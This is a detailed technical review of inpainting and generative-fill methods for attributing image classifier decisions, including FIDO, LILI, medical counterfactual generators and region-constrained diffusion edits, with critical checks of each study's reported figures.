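This is a Bernoulli mask. The search starts with every θ at 0.5. In each round, it draws a batch of masks, fills the masked pixels, runs the classifier and adjusts the probabilities. A coin toss has no gradient, so the program uses a smooth approximation to work out the direction of each adjustment. After 300 rounds, or about a minute on one graphics processor, the probabilities themselves form the attribution map. FIDO can pursue either of two objectives:

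- **Smallest region to delete:** lower the class score as much as possible while replacing as few pixels as possible.
- **Smallest region to keep:** hold the class score as high as possible while keeping as few original pixels as possible and generating the rest.

The first works in the removal direction. The second resembles insertion, except that the surroundings are generated instead of coming from a reference image.

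Chang and colleagues preferred the second objective because the first, deletion, produced more stray specks, especially with a mean-colour fill. They suspect that deletion is too easy, because raising the probability of any of the other 999 classes lowers that of the class under test. A few scattered changes can therefore be enough, as in an adversarial example. It is harder to make the classifier more confident in one particular class.

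### Six fills and two rankings

They then ran the "keep" search with six fills. The mean colour, a blurred copy and random colours ignore the surroundings. The fourth fill, the local average, takes the mean of nearby unmasked pixels. The last two are neural networks, a variational autoencoder (VAE) and a GAN called Contextual Attention. Lower values are better in both columns.

| Fill | Saliency metric | Box localisation error |
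|---|---|---|
| Mean colour | 0.84 | 53.1% |
| Blur | 0.77 | 51.6% |
| Random colours | 0.73 | 50.8% |
| Local average | 0.54 | 46.7% |
| VAE | 0.43 | 50.2% |
| GAN | −0.02 | 57.0% |

For both measures, a program draws the smallest box that contains all the highlighted pixels. Localisation fails if the area shared with a box drawn by a person is no more than half of the area the two boxes cover together. For the saliency metric, the program enlarges the contents of the box to full size, classifies them and calculates

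saliency = log(max(a, 0.05)) − log(p)

where a is the box's share of the image and p is the probability of the class. A box that covers a fifth of the image and gets a probability of 0.8 scores log 0.2 − log 0.8 = −1.39.

The GAN came first on one measure and last on the other. Chang and colleagues explain that its maps highlight small areas that preserve the class, which may be only part of the object or may include context, such as the net around a fish. Their explanation seems reasonable, but neither measure is very demanding. A centred box covering half of every image scored 0.41 and 46.9%, beating five of the six fills on each measure.

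Chang and colleagues also replaced pixels in order of importance and counted how many it took to lower the score. It took the fewest with the GAN maps, but the same GAN filled the pixels in the test, which favours maps made with it. They acknowledge this and note that the VAE and the local average also beat the three simpler fills in the test. The saliency metric is better evidence for the GAN because it crops the image and so needs no fill.

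In another test, Chang and colleagues removed random pixels from 1,000 images and checked how well the classifier still recognised the object. The VAE and the GAN did best. They take this as a sign of quality, since random gaps shouldn't destroy the object. But an inpainter that always restored the removed content would do very well on this test and be useless for explanation.

### One inpainter in three older methods

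Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, put an inpainter into three existing attribution methods. The first is the grey sliding square. The second, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), works in three steps:

1. Divide the image into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. Hide a random selection of them, record the classifier's score and repeat, typically 1,000 times.
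3. Fit a weighted sum that predicts the score from which superpixels are visible, giving more influence to images with fewer hidden ones. Each superpixel's weight is its attribution.

The third method, Meaningful Perturbation, searches for a small area that, when blurred, sharply lowers the model's score for the class. Adding an inpainter to the original version didn't help, so Agarwal and Nguyen simplified the search before adding one. They used DeepFill, the same GAN that FIDO used.

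| Method | Localisation error, original | Localisation error, inpainted | Deletion score, original | Deletion score, inpainted | Stability, original | Stability, inpainted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding square | 41.9% | 39.0% | 0.200 | 0.177 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| LIME | 28.1% | 26.6% | 0.136 | 0.117 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Simplified Meaningful Perturbation | 24.4% | 24.0% | 0.153 | 0.131 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

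The deletion score is the average class probability as pixels are set to zero in order of importance, so lower is better. Because the fill is zeros, the test gives the inpainted versions no built-in advantage. Stability is the similarity between heatmaps when only an arbitrary setting changes, such as the size of the square or LIME's random selections, and 1 means identical. On the saliency metric, the inpainter improved the first and third methods but made little difference to LIME.

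Inpainting improved LIME's stability more with 150 superpixels, where it rose from 0.16 to 0.37, than with 50. Agarwal and Nguyen found a likely reason in the altered images. The classifier gave about a fifth of LIME's greyed images one of three labels ("jigsaw puzzle", "maze" or a type of mushroom), much like the blanked images of Jain and colleagues, while the labels of inpainted images were spread almost evenly. When almost every altered image scores near zero, LIME's weighted sum has little to fit except noise. But inpainting made the sliding-square maps less stable by rank correlation, which fell from 0.40 to 0.32.

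Agarwal and Nguyen reject FIDO's preferred objective, which keeps only the object, because the inpainter must then generate the entire background from that object. The inpainter, DeepFill, learned to do the reverse. Given only a bird, it painted backgrounds containing feathers and beaks. Agarwal and Nguyen's inpainted version of Meaningful Perturbation, which deletes the object instead, had a localisation error of 24.0%, compared with 27.9% for FIDO. The two methods also search differently, so this comparison doesn't show which objective is better.

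The 27.9% is also less than half of the 57.0% that Chang and colleagues reported for FIDO with the same GAN. Agarwal and Nguyen tested only correctly classified images and tuned the cut-off that decides which pixels go in the box, while Chang and colleagues used a fixed cut-off of 0.5. The GAN's last place among the six fills may therefore be partly due to the cut-off.

Agarwal and Nguyen tested how well each fill removes an object by replacing the bird in 1,000 photographs. A classifier still identified the species correctly in 26.4% of the blurred images, 13.3% of the greyed ones and 8.9% of the inpainted ones. Random noise lowered this to 4.4% but looks nothing like a photograph, so low accuracy alone doesn't make a good fill. Inpainting also made LIME less stable on some images, mostly of birds and medium-sized objects. In the examples they show, the inpainted images kept a high score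 for the original class, so the inpainter may not have removed the object.

### When the inpainter paints the object back

*Inpainting Insights* (Lindl, Chaves and Garreau, 2026) presents LILI, a method that runs LIME with LaMa, a newer inpainter that uses information from across the whole image and is fast enough to produce the 1,000 fills LIME typically needs. In one photograph, LILI ranked a sticking plaster as the most important superpixel, but LIME did not with any of eight flat-colour fills. Flat-colour fills can fail when the colour resembles the original or the outline reveals the object.

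LaMa did less well on a photograph of three rose hips. Superpixels rarely follow an object's edge exactly, and here the mask left some of the edge pixels visible. LaMa painted the rose hips again from these pixels. The altered image closely resembled the original, so the region would have appeared unimportant however much the classifier relied on it.

Lindl and colleagues therefore widen the mask. Their program centers a square on each point of a superpixel's outline, extending m pixels in each direction, and adds every pixel inside the square to the mask. When it hides several superpixels at once, it joins their widened masks. Once the wider mask covered the remains of the rose hips, LaMa replaced them with background. *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk* (2018) had already widened object outlines slightly before inpainting to test how classifiers use context.

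If the edges of the rose hips are visible, rose hips are the most likely content, and a perfect sample from the conditional distribution would contain them too. LaMa repainted them, which is wrong only if the investigator wants to know what would happen without them. An inpainter that produces only background, or only healthy tissue, is a more direct way to test that, but it no longer samples from the full conditional distribution.

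Widening also makes the program change pixels outside the superpixel that the attribution is assigned to. Widening a 40×40-pixel superpixel by 8 pixels on each side makes it 56×56, which nearly doubles its area, and most of the added pixels belong to neighbouring superpixels.

An inpainting model can also regenerate a removed object from the shape of the mask. *Mask Consistency Regularization in Object Removal* (2025) reports that diffusion models may do this or may fill the gap with unrelated objects. *OmniEraser* (2025) describes the same problem in earlier inpainters. Widening the mask by a few pixels leaves its silhouette roughly the same. *Mask Consistency Regularization in Object Removal* therefore trains its model with random shapes and rectangles that cover the original mask. An investigator using an already trained inpainter could likewise draw a rectangle to hide the object's outline.

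Shadows and reflections are harder to remove because they lie outside the mask. *OSOR* (2026) presents an inpainter that removes them along with the object. This prevents a leftover shadow from revealing the object, but the measured effect then includes the effect of removing the shadow as well as the region.

An inpainter also tends to restore more of the original when the original was ordinary. In *Analyzing Atypical Local Features in Museum Artifacts using Generative Image Inpainting* (2026), an inpainter replaced distinctive features of museum objects with more common ones, but often gave the masks among them a plausible new eye, nose or mouth. An attribution map made by inpainting therefore partly reflects how unusual each feature is. If a classifier relied equally on an ordinary nose and an unusual ornament, the nose would tend to get less credit.

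### What LILI gains and what it costs

Lindl and colleagues compared LILI with ordinary LIME and with LIME using DeepFill. The saliency figures are averages at each method's best mask width.

| Measure | LIME, mean colour of each superpixel | LIME with DeepFill | LILI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism (FID, lower is better) | 30.5 | 56.5 | 6.7 |
| Saliency metric (lower is better) | −1.63 | −1.74 | −1.82 |
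| Stability (higher is better) | 0.889 | 0.723 | 0.852 |
| Seconds per explanation | 4.4 | 8.7–9.2 | 12.1–12.6 |

The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the features that a neural network extracts from two sets of images, and it is 0 if the features' averages and correlations match. Here one set was 10,000 photographs and the other was five altered versions of each. LILI's 6.7 is far better than the other two results, but an inpainter that perfectly restored every hidden object would also get an FID close to 0, so a low FID doesn't prove that LaMa removed anything. Sarpong and Commey call generative fills the principled remedy for unrealistic inputs, but add that these fills bring in a second model whose validity needs checking. When the fills are used for an explanation, that check has to cover whether the object is gone as well as whether the image looks realistic.

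LILI scores 0.19 better than LIME on the saliency metric, a modest gain equivalent to a box about 17% smaller with the same class probability. Widening the mask by 3 pixels improved LILI's average from −1.77 to −1.82, while widening it by 8 pixels worsened it to −1.69. Yet 8 pixels was the width that removed objects in the examples. The test covered only 100 images with widely varying scores, so these small differences could be chance and give little support for using one width on every image.

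Lindl and colleagues measured stability by making ten maps of each image and checking how consistently the maps ranked the ten most important superpixels. Both inpainting methods were less stable than plain LIME, which contradicts Agarwal and Nguyen's finding, but the two tests differ in several ways. Agarwal and Nguyen's LIME filled superpixels with grey, whereas Lindl and colleagues' version used each superpixel's mean colour, which preserves a coarse version of the picture. Agarwal and Nguyen also compared whole heatmaps instead of the top ten superpixels.

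Lindl and colleagues suggest that inpainting is less stable because a superpixel's fill depends on what else is hidden. If an object covers two superpixels, the inpainter may restore it when either is visible and remove it only when both are hidden. This helps find evidence that single-region tests miss, but LIME fits one fixed weight per superpixel, and a weighted sum can't represent an effect that occurs only when both are hidden.

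### Painting seals out of drone photographs

*Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) studies a detector of harbour seals in drone photographs of Glacier Bay. LIME hides regions at random, but ecologists want to know about animals, so the researchers outlined the detected seals with Segment Anything and replaced them with ice or water using Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model that follows written prompts. They also tried LaMa, but its fills often looked unrealistic or incomplete. Each removal took about 3 to 4.5 seconds, depending on how they made the mask. At that rate, the 1,000 fills for a LIME map would take 50 to 75 minutes.

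The detector had found seals in 44 test images with a confidence of at least 0.40. After the edit, it found none in 36 of them, and average confidence fell from 0.70 to 0.11. The study gives 0.11 as the average for the eight images that still had detections, but every remaining detection scored at least 0.40, so their average can't be lower than that. The figure makes sense as an average over all 44 images with 36 counted as zero, which puts the average for the other eight at about 0.59. The detector was still fairly confident in those eight images, but we can't tell from the average whether it was responding to a repainted seal or to something else.

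The researchers also inserted the seals into 15 generated backgrounds, from forests to offices. The detector found nothing in only 42 of the 660 composites (6.4%), although the rate was 31.8% on beaches. They conclude that it relies on the seals' shape rather than the surroundings. The edits are good evidence that it relies on the seals themselves, but they don't isolate shape, because removing a seal also removes its colour and texture. The 6.4% may also be too low, because on some backgrounds the detector labelled other objects as seals. One such false detection kept a composite from counting as a failure, even if the detector had missed the real seal.

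When the researchers asked Stable Diffusion for boats instead of ice or water, it produced plausible boats in only 20 of the 44 images, and the detector labelled half of those as seals. They infer that the detector confuses the edges and textures of boats and seals. But Stable Diffusion had painted each boat into a seal-shaped gap, so the boats may have kept the seals' outlines. The researchers repeated the edits with rectangular masks, which could separate these explanations, but they report only the run times.

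### Proposing several contents before painting them

In another pair of edits, the fills looked almost the same, but the detector found no seal in one and reported a seal with 0.45 confidence in the other. A single fill is therefore a weak basis for estimating an average effect. LaMa gives only one fill for each image and mask, and the seal study fixed Stable Diffusion's random seed.

Written prompts can produce more varied fills, but they also affect what the test measures. *Don't Just Look, Intervene* (2026) studies models that answer questions about images. It uses another model to list what should and shouldn't appear in the picture to make the correct answer false, and Stable Diffusion then fills the region to match. This efficiently tests whether changing the region can change the answer, but the fills don't represent what would usually be there.

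In *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026) aim for a representative set of replacements. They cover part of a photograph with grey and show it to a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, which proposes up to five mutually exclusive scenarios for the hidden content and gives each a probability. A program draws five times from this list, with repeats allowed. For each draw, the language model writes a caption for one specific version of the scenario, and an image model, FLUX.2 Klein, generates it, changing only the hidden pixels. The language model never receives the original content or the correct label.

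They used these images to measure how much of a prediction's uncertainty comes from missing input, so that a system can tell when to ask for clarification. They did not use them to explain which regions matter. For a single classifier, their measure is

specification uncertainty = average of KL(prediction for one fill ‖ average prediction over all fills)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of class probabilities is from another. If every fill leads to the same prediction, the divergence is 0, and revealing the hidden part shouldn't change the prediction. In a test on 499 photographs with 20 classifiers, the masks covered 10%, 50% or 100% of the box around the object. The measure ranked a 50% mask above a 10% mask 80% of the time, and a 100% mask above a 10% mask 93% of the time.

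A region's importance differs from specification uncertainty because it requires a comparison with the original image. Suppose the original has a "dog" score of 0.9, and all five fills give identical predictions with a "dog" score of 0.2. Specification uncertainty is then 0, but the region's effect is 0.7, which is the original score minus the five fills' average score.

Five draws can easily miss an unlikely scenario. Generating one image for every scenario and weighting the scores by probability would avoid this, although one image can't cover all the variation within a scenario. The probabilities also come from the language model and may be wrong, and Vashurin and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates are only as good as those probabilities.

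Their experiments also don't show how much the language model adds. In a separate test on questions about images, they gave FLUX.1 Fill the same general prompt every time, with no proposed scenarios. Their measure still ranked images with 30% of the area hidden above images with 10% hidden about 66% of the time. The two results aren't comparable, though, because the photographs, masks and task were different. Before using the scenarios to explain a classifier, a researcher could hide parts of many ordinary photographs and check whether scenarios given a probability of 30% are correct about 30% of the time.

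## Generating healthy tissue or features of another class

If the mask leaves a tumour's rim or the swelling around it visible, an inpainter trained on both healthy and diseased scans can paint the tumour back in, as LaMa did with the rose hips. The disease score then barely falls. A patch from a real healthy scan removes the tumour but may not fit the patient's anatomy. Several research groups have therefore trained generative models to produce healthy tissue that fits, or features of another class.

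### Why the training scans matter

Suppose an investigator removes a region containing a mass (a lump that may be cancerous) from a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast). Based on the surrounding tissue, the probability that the region contained a mass is 80%. The classifier's disease score is 0.9 with a mass in the region and 0.2 with healthy tissue there. An ideal inpainter trained on all scans would paint a mass four times out of five, so the average score would be 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76, and the region's effect would be only 0.9 − 0.76 = 0.14. An inpainter that always paints healthy tissue would give an effect of 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7.

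The first inpainter samples from p(x_r | rest) and the second from p(x_r | rest, healthy). Training an inpainter on healthy scans gives only an approximation of the second distribution. Healthy scans never show part of a tumour, so the inpainter hasn't learned what healthy tissue beside a tumour looks like, and it may continue the tumour's bright rim into the hole. It also learns anything else the healthy scans have in common, such as the image texture of a particular scanner.

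### Searching for the smallest region to replace

*Interpreting Medical Image Classifiers by Optimization Based Counterfactual Impact Analysis* (Major, Lenis and colleagues, 2020) trains an inpainter on 2,000 healthy mammograms and uses it to explain a classifier that separates healthy mammograms from those with masses.

The inpainter is a network of partial convolutions. An ordinary convolution calculates a weighted sum of all the pixels in a small window, including the empty ones. A partial convolution uses only the known pixels and divides by their number. If four of the nine pixels in a window are known, the network calculates a value from those four and then treats the window's center as known, so the hole shrinks from its edges with each layer. The researchers cut up to 400 small holes in each healthy scan and trained the network to restore the missing pixels, match the overall texture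 and avoid abrupt transitions.

To explain a prediction, a program starts with a regular grid of holes and adjusts the mask in 100 steps. At each step, it inpaints the holes, runs the classifier on the result x′ and changes the mask to reduce

loss = −log h(x′) − [L(x′) − L(x)] + 0.1 · roughness + 0.1 · size

where h is the probability of "healthy" and L is its log-odds, log(h / (1 − h)). If inpainting raises h from 0.1 to 0.8, the first two terms together fall from 2.30 to −3.36. The last two terms keep the mask smooth and small. The printed formula uses the probability of a class c and describes c as the disease, but minimising it would then make the scan look more diseased. It does what the researchers describe if c is "healthy".

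They first checked the inpainter on 334 test scans with masses and 778 healthy ones. Without inpainting, the classifier ranked a random scan with a mass above a random healthy scan 89% of the time. This fell to 88% when they inpainted random holes in healthy tissue and to 83% when they inpainted mass tissue. Inpainting healthy tissue therefore had little effect on the classifier. But 83% is still far above the 50% expected from guessing, so much of the evidence survived. The inpainting may have left parts of the masses in place, or the classifier may also rely on something other than the masses.

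The researchers then compared their maps with two older kinds. A class activation map (CAM) comes from the network's last feature layer, and a gradient map shows how sensitive the score is to each pixel. Both cover the whole image, so the researchers kept only the strongest pixels in each.

| Map | Average distance from the mass | Average Hausdorff distance | Share of the breast covered |
|---|---|---|---|
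| Healthy inpainting | 137 pixels | 227 pixels | 2% |
| CAM, strongest 50% | 200 pixels | 359 pixels | 43% |
| CAM, strongest 10% | 144 pixels | 232 pixels | 10% |
| Gradient, strongest 50% | 164 pixels | 371 pixels | 50% |
| Gradient, strongest 10% | 166 pixels | 329 pixels | 10% |

The first column compares the centres of the highlighted areas with the centre of the mass. The Hausdorff distance is the greatest distance from any point on either shape to the nearest point on the other. Inpainting did best on both measures, but its lead over CAM nearly disappears when CAM keeps only its strongest 10%. Nobody compared the methods at the same 2% coverage. An average distance of 137 pixels is also large for a 576×448-pixel image.

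When the researchers removed the penalties on roughness and size, the maps broke up into scattered specks and the average distance rose to 163 pixels. Chang and colleagues attributed similar specks to the 999 other classes whose scores a fill could raise. Here there was only one other class, so that can't be the whole explanation.

These distances are only an indirect test, because the classifier may rely on something other than the mass. The comparison also leaves out blurred and noisy fills, which the researchers considered unsuitable for mammograms, so it doesn't show how much the healthy fill itself contributed.

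The data may also contain a shortcut, because the scans with masses came from a curated subset of a mammography database and the healthy scans came from the original database. If the two sets were processed differently, healthy inpainting could lower the disease score by changing the texture. Inpainting regions that are already healthy in the scans with masses would test for this.

### Finding the region in one pass

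The search took 27 seconds per scan. To make it faster, *Domain aware medical image classifier interpretation by counterfactual impact analysis* (Lenis, Major and colleagues, 2020) trained a second network to predict the region directly. Its first half is the classifier with its weights frozen, and its second half combines the classifier's features at four resolutions into a mask. During training, a healthy-tissue inpainter fills the proposed region, the classifier scores the result, and the second half learns to propose regions whose replacement lowers the disease score. Training also limits the size of the region and favours compact shapes.

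After training, the network needs neither the inpainter nor a search. It produced 75 mammogram maps per second, about 2,000 times as many as the earlier method. Lenis and colleagues counted a mass as found if a box around it and a box around a highlighted area overlapped by at least an eighth of the total area they covered. (The paper prints the inequality the other way round, presumably by mistake.) The network found 45% of the masses. The researchers tried keeping different numbers of pixels from the Grad-CAM and gradient maps, which found at most 28% and 30%, respectively. The network's average Hausdorff distance was 188 pixels, compared with 244 for the best version of Grad-CAM and 241 for the best version of the gradient maps.

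They also trained the system on chest X-rays, 700 with tuberculosis and 1,700 without. The maps covered 6% of the image on average, but these X-rays had no outlines of the disease, so nobody could measure how accurately the maps located it.

The fast network only predicts which region would lower the score, whereas the slower method replaces the region and observes the new score. Lenis and colleagues don't report how often inpainting the predicted region brought the score below the classifier's threshold. A user can check whether it does for any scan by inpainting the region and running the classifier once more.

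### A generator trained to reverse the diagnosis

In both of these methods, the classifier influences where the replacement goes, but the inpainter decides what to paint without it. A generator can also use the classifier's output to choose the content. Shvetsov, Ariva and colleagues (2024), in *COIN*, trained a GAN to turn a scan that a classifier labels abnormal into one that it labels normal. The generator G produces a map of changes, which a program adds to the scan:

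x′ = x + G(x)

Because G doesn't have to redraw the whole scan, it introduces fewer unwanted changes. The classifier stays fixed while G learns to meet four goals: the classifier's probability of "abnormal" for x′ should be near 0, a second network should not be able to tell x′ from a real scan, x′ should stay close to x even if G processes it again, and the changes should be smooth.

Shvetsov and colleagues wanted to outline kidney tumours without training on outlines, which take radiologists a long time to draw. The classifier's training labels recorded only whether each slice of a CT scan contained a tumour. The difference between x and x′ served as the outline. They tested this on scans from 291 patients with kidney tumours and 300 controls at Tartu University Hospital in Estonia, and on other scans with artificial blobs in the kidneys. They measured intersection over union (IoU), the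 area that the predicted and true outlines share divided by the area they cover together.

| Method | IoU, artificial blobs | IoU, kidney tumours |
|---|---|---|
| LayerCAM | 0.026 | 0.296 |
| ScoreCAM, another heatmap method | 0.030 | 0.293 |
| RISE | 0.397 | 0.294 |
| An earlier counterfactual GAN, rebuilt | 0.445 | 0.352 |
| COIN | 0.646 | 0.432 |

The comparison with the heatmaps is uneven because the researchers removed specks from the GANs' outlines and kept only the largest connected area, but did not do this for the heatmaps. The comparison with the earlier GAN is fairer, although the researchers had to rebuild that method without its original code.

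On the artificial blobs, COIN changed the classifier's output by more than 0.8 in 99.7% of cases. When the researchers dropped the goal that involves the classifier, this still happened in 64% of cases, with an IoU of 0.424. The generator had evidently learned to remove many blobs just by making scans look normal. Its edits therefore reflect both what the classifier responds to and what the generator has learned about kidneys, and the difference image doesn't separate the two.

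### A generator without a classifier

In *Seeing What Shouldn't Be There*, Murtaza (2026) introduces CX-GAN, which trains two generators together, without a classifier, on unpaired images of patients and healthy people. One generator turns a patient's image into a healthy version. The other takes the healthy version and produces a map of changes that, when added to the healthy version, should restore the original image. If the original can be restored this way, the healthy version has probably preserved most of the patient's anatomy, and the map shows how the two images differ.

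The training data included 662 chest X-rays, about half with tuberculosis, and 3,637 brain MRI slices, most with tumours. On the brain slices, the maps' IoU with the tumours was 91.4%, compared with 89.5% for VA-GAN, an earlier GAN that also maps the difference between patients and healthy people, and 54.7% for Grad-CAM. On the X-rays, the IoU was 74.7%, compared with 29.2% for VA-GAN and 32.3% for Grad-CAM.

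The large lead over VA-GAN on X-rays is doubtful. VA-GAN's Dice index, another measure of overlap, was 53.9%. For any pair of outlines, Dice = 2·IoU / (1 + IoU), so an average IoU of 29.2% implies an average Dice of at most about 45%. At least one of the two figures must be wrong, unless Murtaza averaged them differently.

CX-GAN may be good at finding disease, but it can't explain a particular classifier. Murtaza presents its maps as reasons for a model's decision, although the training objectives don't include that model. If one hospital's classifier relied on the lungs and another's relied on the edges of the X-ray, CX-GAN would give both hospitals the same map. To connect the map to a classifier, an investigator would have to run the healthy version of the X-ray through that classifier, then replace one changed area at a time to see which changes affect the score.

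### Confining the changes to one region

Unrestricted edits are also hard to interpret, even when the classifier guides them. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues, 2025) shows a photograph of a jay that an earlier method altered until the classifier labelled it "bulbul". The method had changed the bird's head and feathers, the texture of the branch and even the copyright caption. The new image looks convincing, but nobody can tell which of these changes mattered, and viewers will probably notice the ones they already expected to matter, such as the feathers.

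They solve this by choosing a region first and leaving every pixel outside it unchanged. They change the jay's label once by altering only the head and once by altering only the body. The region can come from a segmentation model, a person with a digital brush, or an attribution map. To get a region from an attribution map, a program divides the image into small squares, adds up the importance of the pixels in each, and selects the highest-scoring squares until they cover, for example, 10% of the image.

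The content comes from an image-to-image Schrödinger bridge, a relative of the diffusion model. An ordinary diffusion model starts from pure noise. The bridge has learned from pairs of damaged and intact photographs, so it starts from the query image with noise in the region and turns the noise into content that fits. The researchers guide it with the classifier in a loop of 100 steps:

1. The bridge predicts what the finished image will look like.
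2. The classifier scores that prediction, and a program calculates which pixel changes would raise the score of the target class.
3. The program smooths these changes over successive steps, scales them and applies them to the unfinished image.
4. The bridge moves the image a little closer to its prediction.

Scoring the predicted image instead of the noisy one matters because the classifier was never trained on images with noisy patches. In a test that changed zebras into sorrels (reddish-brown horses) and sorrels into zebras, this made the images more realistic, lowering the FID from 46.4 to 27.5. Smoothing and scaling lowered it to 20.2, and starting from a mixture of noise and original content instead of noise alone lowered it to 16.1.

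The main test used about 2,000 photographs for each pair of classes, and the region covered 10% of each image. The table compares the method with three earlier diffusion-based methods.

| Method | Zebra/sorrel: FID | Zebra/sorrel: labels changed | Cheetah/cougar: FID | Cheetah/cougar: labels changed | Egyptian/Persian cat: FID | Egyptian/Persian cat: labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
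| ACE | 67.7 | 81.0% | 74.1 | 95.0% | 107.3 | 97.0% |
| LDCE | 84.2 | 88.0% | 71.0 | 100% | 102.7 | 99.0% |
| DVCE | 33.1 | 57.8% | 46.9 | 99.0% | 46.6 | 98.5% |
| Region constraint | 8.0 | 94.7% | 17.2 | 100% | 23.0 | 100% |

The researchers acknowledge that their altered images keep 90% of the original pixels and so resemble the originals, which may make their FID look better than it should. Their advantage over DVCE is smaller but still substantial under a stricter version of FID, which compares the altered images with photographs other than the ones they were made from. For zebras and sorrels, their method scored 16.2 on this version, against 43.9 for DVCE.

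In a small survey, 13 of 15 people with a background in machine learning found the region-constrained images more useful than DVCE's. The examples came from the paper's own figures, and the question was about usefulness, so the survey doesn't show that people understood the classifier better.

Restricting the edit to one region allows a firmer conclusion than an unrestricted edit, because only that region changed. Sobieski and colleagues first claim that the new label must therefore be due to the new head or the new feathers. In an appendix, they acknowledge that a new red eye, for example, might produce the label "bulbul" only in combination with features already in the photograph. The method also can't reveal shortcuts outside the region, because it never changes them.

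### What a region contributes and what could change the decision

A fill made without the classifier and one made with its guidance answer different questions. The first estimates the average effect, which compares the region's content with typical alternatives. A guided fill searches for the alternative that changes the score the most:

largest effect = f(x) − lowest f((1 − m)·x + m·s) among plausible fills s

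Suppose a scan has a disease score of 0.90, and five equally plausible healthy fills give 0.85, 0.90, 0.88, 0.87 and 0.20. Replacing the region lowers the score by 0.16 on average, so the region normally contributes little. The largest drop is 0.70. Both figures are correct, but a reader who mistakes the largest drop for the average will greatly overestimate the region's importance.

Sobieski and colleagues excluded the 70% of pixels that an attribution method rated most important and built the region from the rest. Guided fills covering 10% of the image still changed the label for 79% of zebras and sorrels, 96% of cheetahs and cougars, and 94% of cats. The researchers present this as evidence that their method is versatile, and it is. But if almost any region can change the label, a changed label is poor evidence that the classifier relied on that region in the original photograph. It shows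 only that some content there could outweigh the rest of the image.

The methods differ in which parts of the edit the classifier can influence.

| Method | Location of the change | Content of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Major and colleagues | Guided | Unguided |
| Lenis and colleagues | Guided | Unguided |
| Shvetsov and colleagues | Guided | Guided |
| Murtaza | Unguided | Unguided |
| Sobieski and colleagues | Chosen beforehand, with or without the classifier | Guided |

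Guiding only the location of the mask can also exaggerate an effect. The mammogram search tries many masks and keeps one whose fill sharply lowers the disease score, but part of that drop may be an accident of the particular fill. An investigator can keep the mask and measure its effect again with fills from a different healthy-tissue inpainter. If the effect is much smaller, the original drop was probably due in large part to a peculiarity of the first inpainter.

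A doctor who asks why the classifier reported a tumour needs the average effect of replacing the suspicious area with healthy tissue. Someone looking for weaknesses in the classifier may prefer the guided fill, because even one plausible change that reverses a diagnosis is worth knowing about.

### One opaque model explaining another

A common objection to all of these methods is that they use one model that nobody fully understands to explain another. Kelly and colleagues avoid this by using only the classifier to alter images. Those who use a generator can reply that the classifier gives an image the same score whatever program produced it. If replacing a region lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.2, the classifier did respond to that change.

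This reply is sound, but it applies only to the measured score. The generator still determines which alternatives the investigator sees. If it can't produce some kinds of healthy tissue, the region may seem irrelevant even though the right fill would have changed the score. The generator may also add details that the classifier didn't need, as Kelly and colleagues object.

The second problem is easier to test. Sobieski and colleagues copy the changed pixels into the original image, starting with the largest changes, and track how quickly the classifier's score for the target class rises and its score for the original class falls. Their measure runs from −1 to 1, and a high value means the largest changes cause most of the shift in the prediction. On zebras and sorrels, their method reached 0.74 and DVCE −0.21, so DVCE's largest changes were a poor guide to what changed the label.

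The generator's training data also matter. Sobieski and colleagues object to using Stable Diffusion to explain a classifier trained on about a million photographs, because Stable Diffusion was trained on five billion images. It may add realistic details that were absent from the classifier's training data, and there is no reason to expect the classifier to respond to them meaningfully. The researchers therefore train the generator on the classifier's training images.

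That makes the test fairer to the classifier, but the two models may then share the same misleading associations. If every photograph of a cougar in the training set shows rocks, the generator may add rocks whenever it generates a cougar. The investigator would see a natural scene and might not suspect that the rocks had contributed to the label. Limiting the change to the animal would keep the generator from adding rocks to the background.

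### Realistic changes can still be adversarial

Guiding a generator with a classifier favors fills that exploit irregularities in the classifier, which occur even among realistic images. A fill might then change the label through a faint texture, while the viewer attributes the change to the new ears or stripes.

Bender and colleagues tested for this by checking whether the label also changed for a copy of the classifier, trained to imitate the original from a different random starting point. Quirks of the original's weights will often be missing from the copy.

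Bender and colleagues compared three earlier diffusion methods with their own, Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE). SCE first trains a smoother copy of the classifier, one whose output changes more gradually from one image to the next. It uses this copy to guide its edits to the image, but stops only when the original classifier changes its label. Multiplying the two success rates they report gives the share of all test images whose edits changed the labels from both the original classifier and the copy.

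| Method | Smiling faces | Blond hair | Smiling faces with a misleading tag | Tissue slides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 97% | 41% | 19% | 16% |
| DiME | 91% | 59% | 11% | 41% |
| FastDiME | 78% | 39% | 9% | 47% |
| SCE | 75% | 89% | 94% | 53% |

In the third column, the researchers added a copyright-style tag that correlated with smiling to the training photographs, so that the classifier would learn to rely on it. DiME changed the original classifier's label in 88.5% of these photographs, but only 12.4% of those changes also worked on the copy. In the fourth column, all the malignant tissue came from one hospital and all the benign tissue from another.

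The test favours SCE somewhat because SCE searches with one imitation of the classifier and the researchers grade its results with another. On ordinary smiling faces, SCE also came last in the table because it changed fewer labels in the first place.

Using the altered images to repair the classifier provides more independent evidence. A simulated user, given the correct answers, used the images to add corrected training examples, and the researchers retrained the classifier. On smiling faces with the tag, SCE's images removed 70% of the errors on photographs without the false correlation, compared with 38% for ACE, 8% for FastDiME and 3% for DiME. On the tissue slides, SCE's images removed 22%, FastDiME's 16% and ACE's 7%, while DiME's made the classifier slightly worse.

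The comparison doesn't include region-constrained fills. Sobieski and colleagues reduce the classifier's influence late in the process, when the bridge adds fine detail, partly to avoid adversarial changes. But a region constraint controls only where a change occurs, and an adversarial texture can fit inside a small region.

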